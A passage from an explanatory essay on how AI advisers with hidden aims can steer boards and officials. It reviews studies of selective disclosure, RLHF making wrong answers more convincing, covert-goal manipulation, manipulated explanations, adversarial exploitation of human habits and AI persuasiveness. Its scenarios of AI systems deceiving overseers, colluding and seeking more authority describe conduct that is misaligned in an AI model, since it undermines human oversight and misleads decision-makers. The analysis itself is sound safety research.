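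Too much information can hide the truth, just as too little can. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the seller shows him the most favourable ones. For example, a board might have time to read only 20 records from a system that has attempted 10,000 tasks. The system can show 20 successes whether it succeeds 99% of the time or 60%. Even if the board suspects that it is seeing the best 20, it cannot tell from them which success rate the system has.

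*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) describes a more refined strategy for an adviser with a large set of real data, which is to drop observations until the rest looks like the natural record of something better. The system that succeeds 60% of the time has 6,000 successes and 4,000 failures. If it hands over all the successes and 60 of the failures, the board sees a believable success rate of 99%. An honest system with little data suffers, because its complete record attracts the suspicion that some failures were removed. In this example, the board needs a count of tasks that the system does not control. If it knows there were 10,000, it will ask about the missing 3,940.

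Milgrom's conditions therefore become harder to meet as the gap in knowledge widens. A board can still demand the answer to a specific question, or a complete log that someone else keeps, and assume that a refusal hides bad news. But it cannot ask about facts it has never thought of, and it cannot read all the information a system holds.

### Setting advisers against each other

Courts rely on a defence lawyer as well as the judge's suspicion. The lawyer would order another test to clear the 30 innocent people among the 60 with a "guilty" result. If the lawyer's own tests let guilty people through, the prosecutor would have a reason to expose them. Each side can add to what the other has revealed but cannot remove any of it, so while the judge is unsure about any defendant, one side can gain by telling her more. In theory, this continues until she knows the truth about everyone.

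Wu and Ye's experiment gives this some support. When a second adviser with opposing interests could add information, the two together revealed more than a single adviser did, and the first adviser relied less on noisy tests.

The argument holds only if rivals can find out the same things and want different outcomes. A human critic has a motive to expose a superintelligent system but may not be able to design the test that would do it. Another AI system of similar ability could design that test but might prefer not to. Two copies of the same model probably share their aims, and systems from competing companies may share the most important one.

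*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., 2025) shows that several AI advisers with the wrong aims can serve a person about as well as one with the right aims if some weighted mix of the advisers' aims comes close to the person's own. For example, a shipping company that wants both profit and safety could do well with one adviser that pursues only profit and another that pursues only safety. In the paper's simulations, competition among advisers reliably helped the person when this condition roughly held. The condition becomes easier to meet as more varied models become available.

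But suppose both advisers also want AI systems to have more authority. Every mix of their aims then includes that wish, which the company does not share. The advisers might expose each other's errors about profit and safety while neither mentions the dangers of giving AI systems more authority. Variety among advisers helps only if at least one would gain from revealing what the others want to hide. Otherwise, the board is in the same position as if it had a single adviser. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies that case, asking how accurate a person's decisions can remain when the only adviser has the wrong aims.

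### Four methods compared

Kamenica (2019) separates influence through incentives, such as inducements, from influence through information. Agenda-setting can work without either.

| Method | What it needs | What evidence it leaves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude deception | A false claim that nobody checks in time | A false statement or forged document | Someone compares it with an independent source |
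| Selective truth | Control over what people measure or read | Accurate statements, with gaps that show only against a full record | Someone asks a precise question, obtains the full record or hears from a well-informed rival |
| Agenda-setting | Control over the options or the order of votes, and knowledge of what members want | An ordinary-looking agenda and minutes | Members add their own options and vote on every pair, and one option beats all the others |
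| Inducement | Something to offer, and a recipient who believes the offer | A payment or promise, unless it passes as normal business | The recipient refuses or reports it, or rules exclude members who stand to gain |

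## Why do people fail to notice an adviser with hidden aims?

A director can check her adviser by asking a precise question, demanding the full record or consulting a rival adviser, but first she has to suspect something. People usually become suspicious when a claim proves false, when an adviser obviously stands to gain, or when advice turns out badly. All of these signs may be absent if an AI system misleads with true statements, has no visible interest in the outcome and gives advice whose results take years to emerge.

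A decision-maker has time to check only some of what an adviser tells her. Suppose the system gives a shipping company's director a briefing paper with 400 factual claims, five of them misleading. If each claim takes ten minutes to check and she has three free hours, she can check 18. If she picks them at random, she has about a one-in-five chance of checking any of the misleading ones. Her chances are worse if the system can predict which claims she will pick. She may also be unable to judge what she finds. If one claim is that the system's software would withstand an attack, she needs a security specialist to confirm it, and she has to choose that specialist partly on trust.

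When people can't verify a claim, they tend to judge it by how clear, consistent and impartial it sounds. This works tolerably well with human advisers, because most people find it hard to keep a false story consistent, but it works badly with a machine that can argue fluently for either side. People's confidence then depends on how well the machine argues, and it can rise while their accuracy falls.

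### Checking against the clock

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the chatbot to earn higher predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, whether or not they are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch.

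The study used two small models, both very weak by present standards. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote computer programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one. The table shows how well the evaluators judged each model's output before and after the model was trained.

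| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Share of all judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: predicted ratings from a public chatbot website | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved of their work more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. Carelessness does not explain this. On the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a mistaken one, and they used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

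Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. One evaluator accepted made-up figures about the economic benefits of free access to research because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet only the earlier program failed the evaluator's tests. The trained model had never seen the evaluator's tests, but it had learned to pass the kind of simple tests that people write when they are in a hurry.

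Evaluators also became surer of their mistakes. On the reading task, they said they were completely confident in more of the wrong answers after training. On the programming task, they more often chose 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged them from answering "unsure", so these figures are rough.

Later work has cast doubt on how the models came to be misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the training. Their longer post on LessWrong explains that the training software cut off each story at about a tenth of the average story length, so the model usually could not have known the answer. The program that scored the model's arguments was not given the story. When they used the full stories and a newer model, training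 made the answers more accurate, but they tried this in only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Some programming problems were cut short too, though Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply that many companies shorten texts this way, and that real supervisors don't have time to read long sources either.

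The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but the evaluators still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers on the reading task, despite their experience and a reason to be careful. The flawed set-up may even resemble some real situations in which an adviser doesn't know the answer and its judges can't check, so training can only make the adviser sound better.

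### An adviser that seems to be on your side

People expect a sales pitch from a salesperson but may not expect one from a chatbot, especially on a question that seems to be about numbers. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) compared how 233 people responded to three versions of GPT-4o. Half made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

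Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a probable scam available only by pre-order, a model over the stated budget, and a cheap one with a costly subscription. For the emotional problems, they were avoiding the problem, venting and self-blame. Participants scored all four options out of ten, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then scored the options again. Sabour and colleagues treated the highest-scoring option as the person's choice.

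The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The second agent had a hidden aim of steering the user towards one particular harmful option. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points for success, 50 if the user picked another harmful option and none if the user picked the good one. The third agent had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

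| Topic and agent | Choices that shifted to a harmful option | People who found the agent helpful | People who mentioned signs of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
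| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.8% |

The paper's abstract instead gives financial figures of 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim. The figures above come from the paper's detailed tables, where each agent's four possible outcomes add up to 100%. They would not with the abstract's figures. A "shift to a harmful option" also includes switching from one bad option to another, so not everyone in the first column had started with a good choice.

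The tactics didn't increase harmful choices, and they may have made the agent's influence easier to notice. Two manipulative agents, one with the tactics and one without, each discussed financial choices with 38 people. Eleven people mentioned signs of influence from the agent with the tactics and 5 from the agent without them, though a gap that size could be chance. Sabour and colleagues never asked directly about hidden motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. More than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative agent still called it helpful.

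Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the agent without the list of manipulation tactics was also instructed to influence people covertly. It received each participant's personality scores and had to consider the vulnerabilities associated with them. The result shows that a capable model doesn't need a list of tactics once someone has told it to manipulate. Sabour and colleagues also suggest that people trusted the agents too much on financial questions because machines seem objective. This is plausible, but people who trusted AI more made only slightly worse financial choices, and the difference could be due to chance.

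A bad result is also weak evidence of a hidden aim, because honest advisers produce bad results too. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that her adviser has a hidden aim, and later learns that she switched to a harmful option after talking to it. With the financial figures above, Bayes' rule raises her suspicion only to 19%:

(0.1 × 0.614) / (0.1 × 0.614 + 0.9 × 0.283) ≈ 0.19

After three such results in a row, her suspicion should be about 53%, if the results are independent. A shopper might learn this much in a month, but a board that votes only once gets a single result.

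### Financial choices on a larger scale

Google DeepMind has run much larger experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants in the financial studies believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one, discussed the decision with the model and then divided the money again. The model had a covert goal of moving money into one of the funds.

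One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another had the same goal but instructions not to invent information or deceive. A comparison group read cards with arguments slanted towards one fund. Other studies used the same design for political issues and for fictional health supplements. The table shows how many of the people who at first leaned against the option favoured by the model or the cards switched to it. The percentages follow from the paper's counts, except that one political count is incomplete and the 49% is an estimate from the other figures.

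| Topic | Slanted cards | Model with a covert goal, told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | about 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the financial studies, the model told not to deceive changed nearly as many people's minds as the one told to manipulate, and the small gap between them could be chance. This is better evidence than Sabour and colleagues' that a covert goal can be enough to change people's minds. Participants didn't seem to notice the goal. When asked how much they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, they gave both versions an average of about 3.8 out of 5 on financial questions.

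The comparison didn't include an honest adviser. The cards were slanted too, so it shows only how much more a conversation changed people's minds than a slanted text did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking with the model may have helped people engage with the technical details, so some may have switched for good reasons. The covert goal also wasn't always harmful, since the model sometimes promoted the safer fund.

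Participants could also keep a bonus of about $1 or bet it on the portfolio they had chosen. About 52% of those who had read the cards bet at least some of it, compared with 60% and 62% of those who had talked to the two versions of the model. The conversations therefore made people more willing to act on their decision. But people bet on whichever portfolio they had chosen, so a bet doesn't show that someone followed the model's advice.

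The results were weaker in the health tests, where people found the model repetitive and less helpful. Akbulut and colleagues think its safety training may have made it less engaging on medical questions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. Results differed between countries too, mostly between India and the other two, so an organisation can't assume that a test on one topic or population applies to another.

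Checking for crude pressure would have revealed little of this influence. In the political conversations, another language model checked the replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version, yet the two changed similar numbers of minds. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while vilifying other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the checking model was unreliable on borderline cases.

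### Explanations that fit the listener

A careful decision-maker might ask an AI system to explain its recommendation. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) showed that the explanation can also be used to steer her. In one of the study's four tasks, participants read a short profile of a criminal defendant and judged whether the person would reoffend within two years. An AI system gave its prediction and a score for how much each fact, such as age or previous convictions, had contributed to it. The other three tasks concerned people's incomes, political bias in texts and toxic language.

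Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to an AI system's predictions and explanations. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions, and these networks were right 65% to 79% of the time. They then searched for explanations that, according to the networks, would lead people to a chosen answer. They left the AI system's predictions unchanged, and each altered explanation still had to support its prediction. For the reoffending task, they sought explanations that would make people expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to.

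New participants saw either the altered explanations or standard ones. In three of the four tasks, the altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on one of two measures, the one that compared how often people made each kind of mistake about different groups. Yet participants rated the altered explanations no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones.

Li and Yin also used the method to improve people's decisions, by encouraging them to accept predictions that were probably right and reject those that were probably wrong. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks, but participants did not rate these explanations any more highly. Their ratings therefore did not show whether an explanation was helping or harming them. To find out, they would have needed to compare the explanation with how the AI system had actually reached its prediction, which they could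 not do.

### Learning a person's habits

This kind of influence doesn't require conversation. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a three-step method to steer people with only rewards and the timing of what appeared on a screen.

1. They recorded people playing a simple game and fitted a small neural network to predict each person's next move from the moves and rewards so far.
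2. They trained a second program, the adversary, against this simulated player. The adversary controlled part of the game and earned points when the simulated player did what it wanted. Training it on real people would have taken far too long.
3. They set the adversary against new people. In two of the three games, the network followed each person's moves, and the adversary used its estimate of that person's state to choose what to do next.

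In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary's task was to get them to choose one of the squares more often, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 people who played against it chose the target square 70% of the time, whereas one might expect about half with equal rewards.

The adversary began by rewarding the target square until the player settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Both squares offered the same number of rewards, and every smiley face was real. But players saw only the result of the square they picked, so they drew a reasonable conclusion from a sample the adversary had arranged.

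The adversary's success depended on an accurate model of people. Dezfouli and colleagues had also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and in simulation that one got the human-like player to choose the target only 58% of the time. A system that understood people better than this small network did would probably do better than 70%, though the game itself puts some limit on how often any adversary can succeed.

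The second game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and had no information about the individual player. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. People made more mistakes late in the game, so the adversary put more of the rare shapes there, spaced far enough apart that players didn't become alert. The effect is modest, but it came from timing alone. Someone who decides when a tired committee sees a difficult item has a similar advantage.

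The third game tested trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest any number of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much of the tripled sum to return. The player made a profit if the partner returned more than a third of it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to play the partner and earn as much as possible over the ten rounds, then tested it on 209 people.

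The adversary repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. If a player invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% of the tripled investment to encourage larger ones. In the last round it returned nothing. For example, a cautious player might invest 4 units, which became 12, and get 9 back. Reassured, she might later invest all 20 of her units, which became 60. If the adversary then returned a quarter of the 60, she would lose 5 units, and if it was the last round, she would lose all 20. The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random.

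The system had learned from the simulated player that early generosity led to larger investments, which were worth more than the early repayments cost. Nobody had programmed it to win people's trust, and it didn't need a concept of betrayal. A goal that covered all ten rounds and a good prediction of how people respond to kindness were enough.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make both sides' earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. It too made high early repayments to players who invested very little, because it could not balance the earnings until they invested more. A cautious player would have seen similar behaviour at first from a fair partner and from one trained to keep her money. The players had a reason to be careful near the end because they knew the game had ten rounds, but a company that gives an AI system a little more authority each year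 does not know which increase will be the last.

To detect this kind of steering, George, Iyer and colleagues later fitted even smaller neural networks to people's choices in the first two games and studied where their preferences eventually settled (*Attractor Inversion*). In ordinary play, people who kept choosing an option without reward became slightly disinclined to choose it. Under the adversary, they settled into a clear preference for the option even without reward. George and colleagues propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's records and treat an unusual shift as a sign of manipulation. People's ordinary play also partly predicted who would be easy to steer. The people who resisted, about 36%, had been nearly indifferent between the options to begin with.

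This could suit a shopping or gaming app, which records thousands of similar choices and can compare them with normal behaviour. It would be much harder to apply to a board that makes a few large and very different decisions a year. George and colleagues also did not study the investment game, which is the closest of the three games to a long relationship with an adviser. Predicting who resists could help an attacker choose targets, as well as helping an auditor.

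### Would trained officials do better?

The people in these experiments had little to lose. Dezfouli and colleagues paid 40 cents plus a cent for each reward or unit earned. Sabour and colleagues paid about £8 for an hour, with a bonus for good dialogue and promptness but none for choosing well. Someone choosing a fitness tracker with imaginary money may follow a chatbot's suggestion just to finish. The products and funds were also fictitious, so participants had no experience of them and nobody to ask. In the political studies, Akbulut and colleagues barred people from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look up the invented charities. An official making a real decision can consult colleagues, read other sources and wait a week.

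For these reasons, an adviser would probably shift fewer decisions by experienced officials than the 60% or so in the financial experiments. But higher stakes help mainly by making people try harder, and effort helps only if they can find out the truth. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had a financial reason to be right and used all the time they had. More time would have helped them, since other people had worked out the correct answers to the same reading questions without a time limit. More time would be less help to an official judging a claim about a superintelligent system's inner workings, which perhaps no human expert could confirm.

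Officials also know more about their own field, but an AI system can ask for authority in a field they don't know. A transport minister who is hard to mislead about ports may be easy to mislead about software. Most of the advisers in these experiments are now old models, and all of them met each person only once, for a short time. A system that had worked in a ministry for five years would have seen how each official argues, what they check and when they get tired.

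A trained safety reviewer has a clear advantage because she expects trouble. Sabour and colleagues told participants that they were studying personalised AI assistance, and Akbulut and colleagues said they were testing new finance and health products, so people had little reason to look for a hidden aim. A warning might have made them more careful, but if it made them distrust all AI advice, they would also have lost the benefit of good advice. In Sabour and colleagues' financial choices, people's average score for the best option rose from 6.2 to 7.2 out of 10 after they talked to the neutral agent.

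An official's strongest protection is probably her staff, who can investigate a claim without asking the system that made it. They protect her much less if they use the same system to write their reports. She would then receive several reports that agree, and would reasonably feel more confident than if she had read only one.

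## How persuasive are AI systems today?

Boards and ministries have always dealt with lobbyists, salespeople and consultants who want something from them. An AI adviser with hidden aims adds to the danger if it is more persuasive than these professionals, or much cheaper. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a review that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI systems about as persuasive as humans on average. More recently, AI systems have beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers, at least in typed conversations with strangers.

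### A contest with champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Three measured opinions and the fourth measured donations. Most of the researchers worked at Oxford University or the UK's AI Security Institute. They preregistered all four experiments, recording their plans before collecting any data.

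In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text chat with a human or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The typical chat had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

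People may answer differently the second time even if nobody tries to persuade them, so a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups. For example, if people who start with the same views end at 55 after talking to a debater and at 47 after the control chat, the debater's effect is 8 percentage points (pp).

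The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. In every group except the ordinary members of the public, the best performer won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead, after a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
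| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on issues they chose themselves | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Its benefit is hard to judge from the table, because the first four leads use the AI models' average over all three experiments and the last uses only the second experiment. In their first experiment, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 pp. Coaching therefore seems to have narrowed the gap by about a third, but the debaters' own performance improved so little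 that the change could be due to chance.

Even the most persuasive of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect of only 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the AI average. The AI models led on all ten issues. Of the people who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The rules favoured fast writers, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers are also used to talking rather than typing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the humans they tested.

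### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI models to about 55 words per message and made them wait about 92 seconds before replying. The estimated lead of these models over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, give or take 1.7.

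The researchers think the AI models won by making more factual claims that someone could look up. The unrestricted models made about 37 of these claims in a typical conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. People who talked to a restricted model rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them were also lower, but by only about half as much.

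The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The restricted models made more than twice as many and were no more persuasive, so the debaters must have persuaded more with each claim or had some other strength. Slowing the models also changed several things at once. A person who receives 294 words at a time may have less chance to think of objections than someone who waits a minute and a half for each short message.

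In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Instructing the models to argue with information made Anthropic's and xAI's models somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. People changed their minds more in conversations where the model suggested taking action, such as calling a state representative, but not in those where it cited more sources and numbers. The result for suggesting action could be because models suggest it to people who are already changing their minds.

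If volume and speed are an AI system's main advantages, they matter less when a human has time to prepare. A consultant with three weeks can fill a briefing paper with as many facts as a board would want to read. The AI system would probably regain its lead once the directors started asking questions, because it could answer each one immediately and at length.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

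A 2024 experiment with 24 models suggested that AI persuasion was levelling off, with larger models bringing smaller and smaller gains. But as Chen and colleagues point out, it tested single messages rather than conversations, and its most advanced models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are now very old.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of model size again, along with several other changes. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The table shows how much each change added to a model's persuasive effect, which averaged 9.4 percentage points.

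| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 pp |
| Moving from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to the March 2025 version | 3.5 pp |
| Choosing each reply with a program that predicts persuasion, in open models | 2.3 pp |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 pp |
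| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 pp |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. The change in post-training raised persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 percentage points the researchers estimated for a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company could therefore release a much more persuasive model without making it larger or intending to make it more persuasive.

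Post-training can also make small models persuasive. Researchers trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. A model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive system would therefore not need to own a leading model.

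Personalisation added at most 1 percentage point, much less than many people had feared, even though the models received people's starting opinions and reasons, and in some versions details such as age and political party. Other results are mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81% better odds of persuading people than human opponents who lacked it. Because both the persuader and the information differed, the experiment cannot show how much the information contributed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for charity raised more money than general ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than general ones.

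None of this shows how much more persuasive a system could become by knowing someone well. A few lines about a stranger's age and politics reveal much less than the years of email that a company's own system might have read.

### Listeners who cannot tell true from false

In the contest with the debaters, listeners barely noticed when the persuader was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up", and found a correlation of only 0.05. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, and listeners felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones.

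Someone who spent ten minutes on each claim would need more than six hours to check the 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation.

More persuasive models also tend to be less accurate. In the *Levers* experiments, 81% of all claims were rated accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to use facts and evidence, and 78% under other instructions. *Levers* estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 pp on average, and by 26.5 pp among people who started out opposed, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

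The false claims don't seem to make these models persuasive. When told to make things up, one model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors probably increase because a model making many claims starts to run out of true ones. A system trying to persuade people with enough true material would therefore gain little from crude deception, which might be exposed later.

How much true material an AI system can use to persuade people depends on the conclusion it is arguing for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. When allowed to lie, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies,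 and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Such an instruction would protect a company's board much less from a system arguing for more authority, because a system that has saved the company money can cite plenty of true facts in its favour, while few support a false conspiracy theory.

### From opinions to signatures and money

A director's vote is an action, and changing people's actions is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment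 and 19.7 in the second.

Giving people information about the issue changed their opinions the most but was the least effective way to get them to sign the petition, though it still increased signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the methods tested increased it by 23.7 points. The effect on opinions came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing came mostly from those who did. On a divided board, a system might therefore need information to persuade opponents and other methods to get hesitant supporters to vote.

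The fourth experiment in the contest with humans used real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a chat with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Compared with the control group, the average gift was about 21p higher (21.3% of the bonus) after a chat with the AI model and about 7p higher (6.6%) after a chat with a canvasser. The AI model got more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

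The sums were tiny, and the money was a bonus people had just received. Still, the result shows that an AI model's advantage can extend beyond questionnaire answers to behaviour.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their first three experiments rate the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

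In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give. Neither the AI model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision.

How quickly persuasion fades matters a great deal in an election campaign that starts months before the vote, but much less when an AI system writes the briefing paper for this afternoon's board meeting. The directors' new opinions need to last only until they vote, and the authority they grant the system stays in force even if they later change their minds. They could vote to take it back, provided the company had not come to depend on the system by then.

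### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Chen and colleagues at Yale compared AI models with campaign advertising. One group watched a short video in which an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with an AI model raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 for an advertisement and 13.6 for the models. The 5.9 is less certain because the video failed to play and the researchers had to adapt a result from an earlier experiment. All these figures count people who moved into support, so they are not comparable with the movements along a 100-point scale in the contest with the debaters.

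The comparison also favours the AI models, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign can show an advertisement to someone waiting for a programme to resume, but it can't make them argue with a chatbot. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion is only moderately cheaper than traditional campaigning once the cost of reaching people is included, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter compared with $100.

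*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. The researchers built a general assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the ordinary assistant, and some of these also had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

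Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation shifted 21 in every 100 people on whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month. The hidden campaign shifted about one in 100, which could be due to chance.

The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned. Even those who did changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Some users seem to have sensed that the assistant was trying to influence them. They rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were a little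 less willing to keep using it.

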